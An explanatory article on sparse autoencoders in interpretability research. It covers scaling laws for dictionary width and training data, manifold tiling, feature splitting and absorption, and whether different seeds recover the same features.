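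The benchmark measures uniqueness, which is the number of different features that the latents match best, divided by the number of latents. If three latents are all closest to the same feature, they count as one feature. Olah's argument starts from a dictionary that "resolved 13 million features", but that number is a count of latents. If some of them duplicate one another, the dictionary has resolved fewer than 13 million features, and it could be missing more of the model's features than the count suggests.

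A second score tests whether a latent fires at the right times. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) explains that this is an F1 score computed between each latent and the feature whose activity it tracks best. A latent that points in the right direction but misses half of the feature's occurrences would do well on a comparison of directions but poorly on this test. Nobody can compute either score on a real language model because the true features are unknown.

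Researchers can train several SAEs on a real model from different random starting points and compare their latents. Song and colleagues did this with Pythia-160M, a small open language model, and paired up similar latents from different SAEs. Among the rarest latents, which fired on fewer than about 2.4 tokens per million, the average similarity within a pair was 0.51, where 1 means identical directions. For the most common latents, it was 0.96. The rarest group had only 127 latents, but similarity rose with frequency across all five frequency groups.

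## Why does a rare feature need a large dictionary and so much data?

An SAE has a fixed number of latents, and its training loss is an average over tokens. A latent for a rare feature lowers that average very little, so using the latent for a common feature usually lowers the loss more. Michaud and colleagues used this idea to model how latents are distributed among features. They adapted a model of whole neural networks that Brill (2024) proposed in *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* to explain why larger networks make smaller errors.

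### The allocation model

In the model, an activation is a sum of features. Feature i is present on a share pᵢ of tokens and may occupy one or more dimensions. Michaud and colleagues assume that each latent fires only when one particular feature is present, and that the latent's direction lies within that feature's dimensions. They also assume that the dimensions of different features are at right angles to each other.

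Under these assumptions, the loss on an activation splits into separate losses for the features present. The squared errors add up by Pythagoras' theorem, and the sparsity penalty is a sum over latents anyway. Suppose an SAE has nᵢ latents for feature i, and let Lᵢ(nᵢ) be the lowest average loss that this many latents can achieve on tokens where the feature is present. The expected loss per token is then

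p₁L₁(n₁) + p₂L₂(n₂) + p₃L₃(n₃) + …

The numbers n₁, n₂, n₃ and so on must add up to N, the total number of latents. Training an SAE then amounts to dividing these N latents among features so that the total loss across features is as small as possible.

Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that real networks violate these assumptions. Superposition, for example, rules out the last one. The model also assumes that training finds the best allocation and that data is unlimited.

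### Ten features

In the simplest case, every feature is a single direction and has strength 1 whenever it is present. A feature without a latent then adds 1 to the loss on each token where it appears. With one latent, the SAE reconstructs the feature exactly, and only the sparsity penalty λ remains. A second latent for the same feature doesn't reduce the loss further. If feature i appears on a fraction pᵢ of tokens, its first latent reduces the average loss per token by pᵢ(1 − λ), so the best way to allocate N latents is to give one to each of the N most frequent features.

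The table applies this rule to ten features whose frequencies fall as 1/rank^1.5, with λ = 0.1. Losses are totals over 10,000 tokens, rounded to whole numbers. Without any latents, the loss is 1,995.

| Feature | Tokens where it is present | Saving from one latent | Loss after adding this latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 900 | 1,095 |
| 2 | 354 | 319 | 776 |
| 3 | 192 | 173 | 604 |
| 4 | 125 | 113 | 491 |
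| 5 | 89 | 80 | 411 |
| 6 | 68 | 61 | 350 |
| 7 | 54 | 49 | 301 |
| 8 | 44 | 40 | 262 |
| 9 | 37 | 33 | 228 |
| 10 | 32 | 29 | 200 |

An SAE with four latents has the lowest loss when it covers features 1 to 4. Moving the fourth latent to feature 10 would raise the loss by 84. Feature 10 comes last only because a latent for it would reduce the loss by about a thirtieth as much as a latent for feature 1. It is no harder to represent than feature 1, and its latent would be just as accurate.

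If the frequencies of a long list of features are proportional to 1/rank^(1+α), the loss from features without a latent falls approximately as N^(−α), where N is the number of latents. If α is 0.5, quadrupling the number of latents halves this loss. Michaud and colleagues point out that this would explain why the loss of real SAEs falls as a power law as they get wider.

### How many tokens does a rare feature need?

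A latent also needs examples, because a ReLU latent learns its direction only from tokens where its activation is above zero.

The rarest concepts that the SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet resolved had a frequency of roughly 1/N, where N is the number of latents. If an SAE needs a fixed number of examples of each feature, the number of training tokens would have to grow in proportion to N. Training computation is proportional to the number of latents times the number of tokens, as Anthropic's April 2024 update explains, so it would grow as N². Finding a hundred times as many features would take a hundred times as many latents and tokens, and so ten thousand times as much computation.

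This estimate is a calculation, and its assumptions may be wrong. The number of examples needed might change with a feature's rarity, and frequencies might fall faster than 1/rank. If they fall as 1/rank^1.5, the hundredfold increase in features requires a thousandfold increase in tokens, and compute rises by a factor of 100,000.

Brill derives a separate law for data because examples, unlike latents, can't be moved to where they are most useful. How often each part of the data occurs determines how many examples of it a sample contains, and a rare part may be missing. If these missing parts cause most of the loss, the loss falls as T^(−α/(1+α)), where T is the number of examples. When α is 0.5, halving the loss takes eight times as much data, compared with four times as many latents in the allocation model.

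Giving every latent even one example takes a lot of data. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (Dalili and Mahdavi, 2026) proves that an SAE with N latents, one active per token, needs about N × ln(N) training tokens or more to have at least an even chance that every latent receives an example. For a billion latents, that is about 21 billion tokens. An SAE with 100 active latents per token might need only a hundredth as many, but learning a latent's direction accurately probably takes many examples.

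The widest SAE in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* has 16 million latents and was trained on 40 billion tokens of GPT-4 activations. A feature that occurs once in 16 million tokens would appear about 2,500 times in that data, and one that occurs once in a billion tokens would appear about 40 times.

The size of the SAE is also an obstacle, because each latent has an encoder vector and a decoder vector, both as long as the activation. Mistral-7B, a model with seven billion parameters, has activations of 4,096 numbers. An SAE on it with a billion latents would have about eight trillion parameters, more than a thousand times as many as the model.

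For small dictionaries, running the language model takes most of the compute. Dalili and Mahdavi found that producing activations for a million tokens on Mistral-7B took about 25 times as long as training their autoencoder on them. At that size, total compute depends mainly on the number of tokens. The N² estimate applies to dictionaries wide enough that training the SAE takes most of the compute.

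### What do the measured scaling laws show?

*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* measured how many tokens an SAE needs before its loss stops improving. For an SAE with N latents, the number grew as N^0.6 for GPT-2 small and N^0.65 for GPT-4. The GPT-4 exponent implies that an SAE with 100 times as many latents needs only about 20 times as many tokens. The table compares this with the estimates above.

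| Basis for the estimate | Latents | Tokens | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured on GPT-4, extrapolated | ×100 | ×20 | ×2,000 |
| Fixed number of examples, frequency falls as 1/rank | ×100 | ×100 | ×10,000 |
| Fixed number of examples, frequency falls as 1/rank^1.5 | ×100 | ×1,000 | ×100,000 |

The OpenAI researchers who measured this trend note that it "must break at some point", because the number of tokens on which each latent receives a training signal would otherwise approach zero. Their 16-million-latent SAE doesn't show whether the trend holds at that width, because they lacked the computing power to train it until its loss stopped improving.

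The measured trend is also for the average loss, which rare features barely affect, so an SAE's loss can level off while the latents for its rarest features are still poorly trained.

In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 or 50 million tokens with otherwise identical SAEs trained on 500 million. With 25 to 50 million tokens, the reconstructions preserved the model's predictions almost as well as with 500 million, but many individual latents differed. The researchers paired the latents of the two SAEs and counted a pair as a match if both the encoder and the decoder directions had a cosine similarity above 0.7. For one design with about 16,000 latents on Gemma 2 2B, only 2% of latents had a match at 5 million tokens, 17% at 25 million and 29% at 50 million. For a standard ReLU SAE, the share rose from 28%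 to 47%.

Ghosh and colleagues note that SAEs trained on the same data from different random starting points also learn different latents, so some of these mismatches may have causes other than a lack of data. But the share of matches rose steadily with more data, so 50 million tokens were not enough for many latents to settle. The results are not broken down by frequency, so they don't establish that rare latents settle last.

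Templeton and colleagues instead looked for the combination of dictionary width and training length that gave the lowest loss for each of several amounts of computation. The best width and training length both grew as power laws with the amount of computation, and width grew somewhat faster. If they had grown at the same rate, the best use of ten thousand times as much computation would have been a hundred times as many latents and a hundred times as many tokens, as in the N² estimate. The similarity may be a coincidence, because their analysis minimizes average loss and does not require any particular number of examples per feature.

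Widening the dictionary reduces error slowly. In the formula that the OpenAI researchers fitted to their GPT-4 results, one part of the error falls as the dictionary widens and the other part doesn't. With 32 active latents per token, the first part falls approximately as N^(−0.16), where N is the dictionary's width, so a hundredfold wider dictionary only about halves it. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports similar exponents, between 0.12 and 0.17, for SAEs trained on vectors that represent the abstracts of scientific papers. In the OpenAI results, larger language models also needed wider SAEs to reach the same error.

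### Dead latents

A wide SAE may fail to use many of its latents. Once a latent stops firing on any token, the ordinary training loss gives it no signal to change. On Claude 3 Sonnet, the share of these dead latents rose from roughly 2% in the narrowest SAE to 65% in the widest. A 32-fold increase in width therefore gave only about eleven times as many living latents, so each living latent required more compute.

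These shares depend heavily on the training method. The 16-million-latent SAE on GPT-4 had 7% dead latents, so it had more living latents than the widest SAE on Claude 3 Sonnet, which was twice as wide. In the same work on GPT-4, up to 90% of latents died in experiments without countermeasures. Two changes helped most. The researchers started training with each latent's encoder direction matching its decoder direction. They also added a second loss term that trains dead latents to reconstruct the error left by the living ones, which increased the compute required by about 10%.

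The second countermeasure may make very rare features harder to capture. It applies to any latent that hasn't fired for about ten million tokens, which can include one that correctly tracks a very rare feature. Training would then push that latent toward whatever error is common at the time. The OpenAI researchers describe one in ten million as "in some sense the minimum density" of their latents, but add that the extra loss term may be weak enough to allow lower frequencies.

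A dictionary with a smaller share of dead latents wastes less compute, but its live latents do not necessarily track new features and may instead divide a common feature more finely.

### Tiling a circle

A feature manifold is a multidimensional feature whose values form a continuous shape. In Mistral-7B, for example, the activations for the twelve months form a ring in calendar order. When Dalili and Mahdavi moved activations around this ring, the model's predictions about dates changed accordingly.

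A circle lies in a plane, so four latents are enough to reconstruct any point on it. Two point in opposite directions along one axis and two along the other, because latents can't have negative values. But additional latents reduce the sparsity penalty, because a latent that points directly at the activation needs a smaller value than the sum of the values needed by two latents on either side of it. A single latent for a pair of features can reduce the penalty for the same reason. The table gives the average sum of the latents' values for latents spaced evenly around a circle of radius 1, when the two nearest latents reconstruct each point exactly.

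| Latents on the circle | Angle between neighbors | Average total of latent values |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 90° | 1.27 |
| 8 | 45° | 1.05 |
| 24 | 15° | 1.01 |

Michaud and colleagues call this "tiling" the manifold, since each latent covers a short arc. When they trained SAEs on points from a circle, the loss kept falling slightly until there were dozens of latents. Dalili and Mahdavi prove a related result for circles and higher-dimensional spheres. Even when a set of perpendicular directions can reconstruct every point, adding any other direction within the same space lowers the penalized loss, as long as the penalty is not too large. Their proof assumes the SAE always finds the best possible latent values, which a real encoder may not do.

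If an SAE allows fewer active latents than the feature has dimensions, it also needs extra latents for accurate reconstruction. Dalili and Mahdavi show that the number of directions required grows at least as fast as (1/ε)^((d−k)/k), where ε is the permitted error, d the number of dimensions and k the number of latents that may be active at once. With one active latent and six dimensions, halving the error multiplies this bound by 32.

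Suppose that feature 1 in the ten-feature example is a manifold, and that n latents reduce its loss to 1/(1 + n) of its original value, a curve chosen only for illustration. The first four latents on feature 1 then reduce the loss by 500, 167, 83 and 50. The fourth reduction is slightly larger than the 49 from a latent for feature 7. An SAE with ten latents therefore has the lowest loss with four on feature 1 and one on each of features 2 to 7. Features 8, 9 and 10 have no latent, even though there are as many latents as features.

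### Two regimes

To see what happens in large dictionaries, Michaud and colleagues assume that every feature has the same loss curve, L(n) = n^(−β). If β is small, the loss falls slowly as latents are added, so a feature can take up many latents before further ones become useless.

At the best allocation, moving a latent from one feature to another can't lower the loss. The last latent must therefore save about the same amount on every feature that has one:

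pᵢ × β × nᵢ^(−(1+β)) = the same value for every covered feature

Solving for nᵢ, with pᵢ proportional to i^(−(1+α)), gives

nᵢ ∝ i^(−γ), where γ = (1+α)/(1+β)

Let D be the number of features that receive at least one latent. The rarest of them has about one, so nᵢ ≈ (D/i)^γ. Adding up all the latents gives

N ≈ D^γ × (1 + 2^(−γ) + 3^(−γ) + … + D^(−γ))

If α is less than β, then γ is less than 1, and the sum in brackets grows as D^(1−γ). N is then proportional to D, so the SAE finds new features at a steady rate as it gets wider. With α = 0.5 and β = 1, for example, it finds about a quarter as many features as it has latents.

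If β is less than α, then γ is greater than 1, and the sum approaches a constant. N is then proportional to D^γ, which gives the discovery law

D(N) ∝ N^((1+β)/(1+α))

Because the exponent is less than 1, the share of latents that capture a new feature falls toward zero as the dictionary grows. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, the exponent is 0.7, so a hundred times as many latents capture only about 25 times as many features. Capturing a hundred times as many features requires about 720 times as many latents. These frequencies also require a thousand times as many tokens, so the total compute rises by a factor of about 720,000.

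A single common manifold can take up most of an SAE's latents. Michaud and colleagues simulated an SAE with 100 million latents, setting α to 0.5 and making only the most frequent feature a manifold. When β was much smaller than α, the SAE found only 3 million features, so about 97% of its latents were on the manifold.

We can check this result by hand using β = 0.05. The three-millionth feature is about 1.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ times as frequent as the most common one, so a latent for it saves about that much. On the manifold, the hundred-millionth latent saves 0.05 × (100 million)^(−1.05), or about 2.0 × 10⁻¹⁰. The two savings are almost equal, as the best allocation requires.

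### Can the loss curve tell the regimes apart?

The loss falls as N^(−α) in the first regime and as N^(−β) in the second, so the measured exponent is the smaller of α and β. If the allocation model applies to GPT-4, the exponent of 0.16 means that either α or β is about 0.16, but it does not identify which.

The frequency threshold in Claude 3 Sonnet doesn't settle the question either. In the theoretical model, the frequency of the rarest covered feature falls as N^(−(1+α)) in the first regime and as N^(−(1+β)) in the second. If the smaller of α and β is about 0.16, the threshold falls as N^(−1.16) in both cases. Over the elevenfold range Templeton and colleagues observed, this differs from 1/N by a factor of only about 1.5, which would be hard to detect with their crude frequency counts.

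Michaud and colleagues tried to estimate α from the Gemma Scope SAEs, a public collection trained on Google's Gemma 2 models. They sorted the latents by firing frequency and plotted frequency against rank on logarithmic axes. The slopes were −0.74 for an SAE with about 16,000 latents and −0.57 for one with about 32,000. From these slopes, they inferred that α would be between 0.5 and 0.7 if each latent corresponded to one feature.

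This appears to be a mistake. They define frequency as proportional to i^(−(1+α)), which has a slope of −(1+α) on such a plot. Slopes of −0.74 and −0.57 would then make α −0.26 and −0.43. Both values are less than any positive β, so they would be evidence against the second regime. The derivation also requires α to be positive, which neither value is. The correction weakens the support for the value of 0.5 used in the simulation.

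The corrected values are not reliable estimates of α either. They come from latents ranked between 100 and 10,000, and frequencies may fall more steeply among rarer ones. Tiling would also make the slope shallower, because it replaces one common feature with many latents that each fire less often. Michaud and colleagues also make a rough estimate of α from the rates at which language models improve with size. This gives a range of 0.07 to 0.34, but they call the approach highly speculative.

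### Does tiling happen in real SAEs?

The value of β depends on the shape of the manifold. On the surfaces of spheres with six to eight dimensions, where every point has the same strength, Michaud and colleagues measured a β of about 0.05, and the loss was still falling at 10,000 latents. When they let the strength vary between 0.5 and 2, the loss stopped falling at about two latents per dimension. The SAEs had learned one latent for each direction along each axis. Two different SAE designs gave this result.

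The encoder may explain the difference. A latent covers only a short arc if its threshold is high enough to exclude points in other directions, but no single threshold does this at all strengths. Suppose a latent fires when the activation extends more than 0.45 along its direction. At strength 0.5, it covers points within 26 degrees of that direction, but at strength 2 it covers points within 77 degrees. A threshold high enough to narrow the arc for strong points would miss weak ones.

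Michaud and colleagues consider varying strength more realistic and cite earlier work that observed it in language models. They call this result probably the strongest argument against harmful tiling. They do not claim to have resolved which regime applies to real SAEs.

They also looked for signs of tiling in Gemma Scope. If thousands of latents covered a circle, neighboring latents would have almost identical directions, but few latents had a neighbor this close. In one SAE with about 262,000 latents, whenever a latent's nearest neighbor had a cosine similarity above 0.97, that neighbor was dead. This is good evidence against dense tiling of circles, but weaker evidence against tiling of manifolds with more dimensions, where thousands of latents can still point in clearly different directions.

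Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, looked for tiling by observing when latents fire. They trained five SAE designs on Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, and studied activations for colors, temperatures, ages, years and days of the week. For each manifold, they selected the most useful latents one at a time and measured how much of the manifold's variance the selected latents explained together. The explained variance kept rising well after the number of latents passed the number of dimensions the manifold occupies, so the SAEs used more latents than they needed.

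Individual latents covered parts of each manifold. For days of the week, different latents were most active in different regions. For calendar years, some latents fired on years with the same final digit, and others indicated the decade. Bhalla and colleagues call this pattern dilution, in which many overlapping latents represent the shape, instead of one small group representing all of it or separate latents representing separate pieces. In artificial data with known manifolds, SAEs reached dilution when many latents could be active at once. They came closest to using one small group for each manifold when about four could be active.

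In an existing SAE for Mistral-7B, Dalili and Mahdavi identified 77 latents that respond to the names of months, although some may represent other properties of the words. The twelve that contribute most to representing months account for only 28% of the 77 latents' total activity on month names.

These studies suggest that some tiling probably occurs in real language models, but on a much smaller scale than in the simulation. Using 77 latents for the months of the year would barely affect a dictionary of several million. Tiling would be a major reason why rare features are missing only if there were many such manifolds, or a few that absorbed a very large number of latents. Bhalla and colleagues chose their manifolds in advance, so their results don't show what share of a dictionary goes to manifolds overall.

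## Is there a definite set of features waiting to be found?

Olah's estimate implies that a dictionary may lack 99% of a network's features, which makes sense only if those features form a definite list. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) call such a list canonical, which means that it is unique (there is only one), complete (it leaves nothing out) and atomic (its units do not break down into simpler ones). Experiments with SAEs of different widths and different random starting values have led many researchers to doubt that SAEs find such a list.

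### Splitting

When researchers train a wider SAE, several narrower latents often replace one broad latent, which is called feature splitting. Bricken and colleagues found a latent for base64, a format that writes arbitrary data as a string of letters and digits. In a wider SAE, it split into one latent that fired on letters, one that fired on digits, and one that fired on base64 text that encodes ordinary keyboard characters.

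When one latent in an SAE splits into three in a wider SAE, it is hard to say what the first SAE lacked. It may have missed three features, or it may have found the one real feature, which the wider SAE then divided. If every latent can split again, the number of features depends on the width the researchers chose.

Leask and colleagues tested whether latents in wider SAEs carry new information. They added latents from one GPT-2 SAE to another with half as many latents, a method they call stitching, and checked whether the reconstruction improved. An improvement means the narrower SAE lacked something. If the reconstruction gets worse, the combined SAE represents the same information twice. Latents whose directions had a cosine similarity below 0.7 with every latent in the narrower SAE tended to improve the reconstruction.

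By this criterion, 657 of the 1,536 latents in one SAE were new compared with those in an SAE of 768 latents. One of the new latents fires on the phrase "make sure". The narrower SAE's average squared error rose from 2.70 on other text to 3.29 on text where this latent fires, while the wider SAE's rose only from 2.23 to 2.52. The narrower dictionary was therefore incomplete, which supports Olah's view that wider dictionaries reveal features narrower ones miss. But many of the wider SAE's other latents were variations on latents the narrower SAE already had.

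### Absorption

In feature absorption, a general latent stops firing in cases that a more specific latent covers. For example, a latent for words that start with L may fail to fire on "lion" if that word has its own latent (Paulo and Belrose, 2025, *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*).

The sparsity penalty can cause this even when the network has a separate feature for each property. Suppose "starts with L" has direction p, "lion" has direction c at right angles to p, and both features have strength 1 when present. The activation is then p on most L words and p + c on "lion". An SAE with one latent along p and another along c must activate both latents on "lion", which gives a penalty of 2λ.

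A different SAE can give the same reconstructions with a lower sparsity penalty. Its first latent still has the direction p, but its encoder vector is p − c. On an ordinary L word, this latent's value is (p − c) · p = 1, and on "lion" it is (p − c) · (p + c) = 0. The second latent points along p + c and reconstructs "lion" alone with a value of √2, so the penalty on "lion" is about 1.41λ. This SAE has no extra latents and a lower loss, but it no longer has a latent that fires on every L word.

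*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, by Kenny Peng, Jon Kleinberg and Nikhil Garg, measures the same effect in SAEs trained on a Google model that turns texts into vectors. For each two-letter beginning, the table gives the share of words on which the latent for "starts with a" fires.

| Width of the SAE | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
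| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

At width 2,048, the SAE has separate latents for "ab", "ap" and "as", and the general latent misses most of those words. It has no separate latent for "ah", and the general latent still fires on all the "ah" words. The "ab" latent's direction also has a sizable component along the general "a" direction, like the second latent in the "lion" example.

The SAE with 2,048 latents still contains the information about "starts with a", but spreads it over several latents. A researcher who tested only the general latent might therefore conclude that the SAE had failed to resolve the feature. Some newer SAE designs arrange latents in levels to prevent this spreading.

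### Do latents break down into simpler parts?

Leask and colleagues found that some latents in wider SAEs resemble several latents in a narrower one, which suggests that the wider SAEs' latents are combinations of the narrower one's. They illustrate this with shapes that have one of three colors and one of three outlines. A dictionary with six latents can describe a blue square by combining "blue" and "square". A dictionary with nine latents can have one for each combination, which lowers the sparsity penalty but adds no information.

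To look for combinations in a real SAE, researchers trained a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of a GPT-2 SAE with 49,152 latents. The meta-SAE had 2,304 latents and used about four to describe each direction. It described the direction of the Albert Einstein latent using latents for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity, and words that start with a capital E.

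A language model given descriptions of these parts picked the right latent from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. But the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so the Einstein direction may include something specific to Einstein that the parts leave out.

Leask and colleagues conclude that no single SAE width gives a unique and complete dictionary of atomic features. They recommend trying several widths and choosing the one that suits the task. They are unsure whether canonical units exist, since other methods might find them. They experimented on two small models, and none of their SAEs were as wide as those trained on Claude 3 Sonnet.

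### The same data with a different seed

SAEs of the same width can also learn different features. Training starts from random parameter values set by a number called the seed. Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs with 32,768 latents each on Pythia-160M, using the same eight billion tokens in the same order and changing only the seed.

They paired the latents one to one to maximize their average similarity, once using the encoder directions and once using the decoder directions. A latent counted as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Only 42% of latents were shared. For SAEs with about 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, a larger model from Meta, the figure was 30%.

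Among nine SAEs trained on Pythia-160M with different random seeds, an average of about 35% of each SAE's latents had no match in any of the other eight. Together, the nine SAEs therefore have more than 100,000 latents that appear in only one SAE, which is about three times the total number of latents in a single SAE.

Those unmatched latents could be features that the other SAEs missed. Many have clear meanings. One fires on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while the closest latent in another SAE fires on single characters inside longer words. Paulo and Belrose infer that a single SAE probably misses many interpretable features. But the nine SAEs could also have divided the same activity in different ways. They favor this kind of explanation overall, and describe a dictionary as a useful decomposition rather than a list of the features a model "truly" uses.

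The strict criterion for a match may exaggerate the disagreement. In one design, Ghosh and colleagues found that only 2% of latents matched after training on 5 million tokens, but the encoder and decoder pairings agreed on a partner for 67%. A looser criterion, however, could match latents that respond to different things. In one moderately similar pair from another design, the first latent responded to medical topics and its partner to mathematical expressions and code.

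### The case for a definite set

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg start from the linear representation hypothesis and ask when a network's features are unique. They assume that every activation is an exact sum of at most K features out of M, and that small groups of feature directions are sufficiently distinct. They also assume that every combination of K features occurs, with strengths that vary freely.

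Under these conditions, they prove that any other dictionary describing the activations exactly must sometimes use at least K active features. One with fewer than M features in total must sometimes use at least 2K. They call the original features atoms because no equally economical dictionary can replace them.

The colored shapes show why the strengths must vary. If "blue" and "square" always have strength 1, a single "blue square" latent reconstructs them perfectly. But if "blue" can be strong while "square" is weak, the activation no longer points along that latent's direction, so the SAE needs two latents again.

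The theorem's conditions are hard to meet because real text does not contain every combination of features. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg acknowledge that the theorem does not prove that atoms exist. Someone who finds its conclusion implausible could take it as a reason to reject the linear representation hypothesis.

Their second theorem is the one on SAEs with too few latents for all the atoms. It requires that each atom sometimes occurs without any given other atom, that the SAE allows the right number of active latents, and that training comes reasonably close to the lowest possible loss. An SAE with m latents is then certain to recover atom i if

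pᵢ ≥ C × (pₘ₊₁ + pₘ₊₂ + … + p_M)

Here the atoms are numbered from most to least common, pᵢ is the frequency of atom i, and C is a constant. The sum in brackets is the combined frequency of all atoms after the first m.

This guarantee is weak when rare features are numerous. If frequency falls as 1/rank^1.5, the number of atoms it covers grows as m^(1/3), which is about 235 for 13 million latents, ignoring a constant factor. Under Zipf's law with 1.3 billion features, the features beyond the first 13 million have a combined frequency about 4.6 times that of the most common feature, so the theorem guarantees nothing if C is at least 1. An SAE may still do much better than the guarantee, as it did in simulations by Peng, Kleinberg and Garg.

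A third theorem allows for hierarchies, in which a specific atom never occurs without a more general one. For instance, a text about jazz is always about music. If the family formed by a general atom and its specific ones is common enough, the theorem guarantees that sufficiently large SAEs have latents that fire at the right times for both the general atom and the specific ones.

### Tests of the theory

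The theory predicts that many latents in a narrow SAE should reappear in every wider one. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg trained SAEs with widths from 512 to 131,072 on the outputs of two embedding models, which represent a whole text as a single vector. About 70% of the latents at width 4,096 had a match in each of the five wider SAEs, with a decoder similarity of at least 0.7. Matching latents by when they fire, rather than by decoder similarity, gave 60% for one model and 66% for the other.

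These figures are higher than the 42% that Paulo and Belrose found, but the two tests are not directly comparable. The embedding test did not require the encoder directions to match, and a latent in a narrow SAE has more possible matches in a wide one. Common latents were also more likely to persist. The result is evidence for a stable set of roughly 2,900 fairly common features, far fewer than the billion or more rare features in Olah's argument.

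The theory also predicts that SAEs trained on different texts will share the features that occur often in both. SAEs with 16,384 latents, trained on five collections of text, shared between 26% and 59% of their latents. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data varies most, depended much more on the collection. Its directions had a median overlap of 1% and a maximum of 15%.

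The third prediction is that general latents lost through splitting or absorption return in wider SAEs. The latent for "starts with a" did return. For letter prefixes, places and biological species, latents on average matched both general and specific labeled categories best at widths of about 65,000 or 131,000.

But the researchers had increased the number of active latents along with the width, from 32 in the narrowest SAEs to 128 in the widest. When they gave the narrower SAEs 128 active latents too, the temporary loss of the "starts with a" latent no longer occurred. This suggests that having too few active latents may be the main cause of splitting, and weakens the evidence that width alone brings general latents back.

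This may explain why Leask and colleagues reached a different conclusion. Their SAEs for GPT-2 had between 35 and 44 active latents on average, even as the width rose from 768 to 98,304. Under the atomic theory, SAEs with too few active latents should learn combinations of features, because one latent can then replace two. Allowing more active latents at the same widths would test this explanation.

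Peng, Kleinberg and Garg suspect that the SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet also allowed too few active latents. They suggest that the latents for places such as Alcatraz and the Presidio, a park in San Francisco, each mix the place with a shared component for the area. Each latent would still track a different place.

All three predictions have been tested only on embedding models. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg suggest testing them next on a language model's internal activations, where Olah's argument applies.

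### Can disagreement between seeds occur when the features are definite?

SAEs trained on the same data can learn different latents in different runs, even when the data has a definite set of features. Song and colleagues trained SAEs with 160 latents on artificial data built from exactly 80 features. The latents matched the true features well, with an average similarity of 0.95, but the average similarity between runs was only 0.77. Because there were more latents than features, different runs could learn different good latents for the same feature. With 80 latents for 800 features, the similarity between runs fell to 0.60. Every feature was equally common in both experiments, so rarity did not cause these differences.

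Some features may also be impossible to identify individually. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) built data with 80 features that could point in independent directions and 20 that lay in a single plane. SAEs trained with different seeds found nearly all of the same 80 features. A latent for one of the other 20 reappeared in another SAE with a probability of only about 0.25, even though the SAEs found similar planes. Unmatched latents in SAEs trained on a language model may likewise be different ways of covering the same small region of activation space, as when SAEs tile a manifold.

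Agreement between seeds therefore doesn't prove that the network uses a definite set of features, and such a set could exist even if seeds disagree. Agreement does show that a method gives a stable answer, which statisticians call identifiability. Song and colleagues adapt a theorem showing that if two dictionaries both reconstruct suitable data exactly with at most k active latents, their directions must match, apart from order and length. For an SAE with 16 latents and k = 3, the theorem assumes 940,800 examples. In practice, a TopK SAE of that size trained on 50,000 examples matched the true features with an average similarity of 0.97, compared with 0.63 for a standard SAE.

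Song and colleagues found an average similarity of about 0.80 between the latents of different TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M, using the training settings that gave the highest consistency. They also found TopK SAEs more consistent than standard ones, whereas Paulo and Belrose found the opposite. The two studies used different widths, layers and measures of agreement, so they don't establish which design is generally more stable.

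Even two SAEs with identical directions may disagree about which features are active. In the pentagon example, features 1 and 3, each at strength 1, produce the same activation as feature 2 alone at strength 0.62. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) prove in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* that a stable dictionary does not guarantee stable latent values. They also give conditions under which the dictionary and the latent values both become nearly identifiable, including low reconstruction error, dense sampling of the data, sufficiently distinct directions for features that occur together, and varied combinations of features. A feature that occurs on one token in a billion would probably fail the sampling condition in any realistic training set.

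### Are rare latents less reproducible?

On Pythia-160M, Song and colleagues found that rarer latents were less similar between runs, as the table shows for all five frequency groups.

| Firings per million tokens | Number of latents | Average similarity between runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 2.4 | 127 | 0.51 |
| 2.4 to 54 | 2,542 | 0.74 |
| 54 to 1,200 | 10,013 | 0.84 |
| 1,200 to 26,700 | 3,548 | 0.89 |
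| 26,700 to 592,200 | 33 | 0.96 |

Similarity varied widely within the rarest group (standard deviation 0.28), so some rare latents were probably quite reproducible. At these rates, a latent in that group would fire about 50 to 1,200 times during training on 500 million tokens, so a shortage of examples could explain some of the disagreement.

In artificial data where some features are much rarer than others, similarity between runs also rose with frequency. Song and colleagues attribute this to rare groups of features receiving only a small share of the latents, so different runs can cover different parts of those groups.

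Paulo and Belrose's results are less clear. The latents that fired most often appeared in all nine of their SAEs, and those that fired least often tended to appear in only one. But many unmatched latents fired more often than latents found in all nine. Rarer latents are less reproducible on average, but rarity cannot account for most of the disagreement between seeds.

Even the rarest features in the table fire at least once in ten million tokens, a hundred times as often as a feature that occurs once in a billion. No one has measured reproducibility at the frequencies in Olah's argument.

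### What does "missing" mean without a definite set?

A dictionary can miss something even if there is no uniquely correct list of features, because the network may use a distinction that no latent or combination of latents tracks. Suppose a model gives different answers about two coffee shops on the same street because its activations for them differ. If the same latents fire with the same values for both shops, the dictionary has lost that distinction.

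Under this definition, splitting base64 into letters and digits reveals a missing feature only if the network treats them differently. Absorption does not necessarily lose anything, because the specific latents together can still identify words that start with "a". If a latent appears with only one seed, an SAE trained with another seed is missing something only if its latents don't track the same distinction. The "make sure" latent shows that the narrower SAE for GPT-2 lost some information, but the stitching test did not measure whether GPT-2 uses it.

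Olah's examples are still relevant, because a model that answers questions about particular shops and street intersections must distinguish between them. But a dictionary does not need a separate latent for every distinction, because combinations of latents can track many of them. For example, the latents for two streets can together identify the intersection where they meet.

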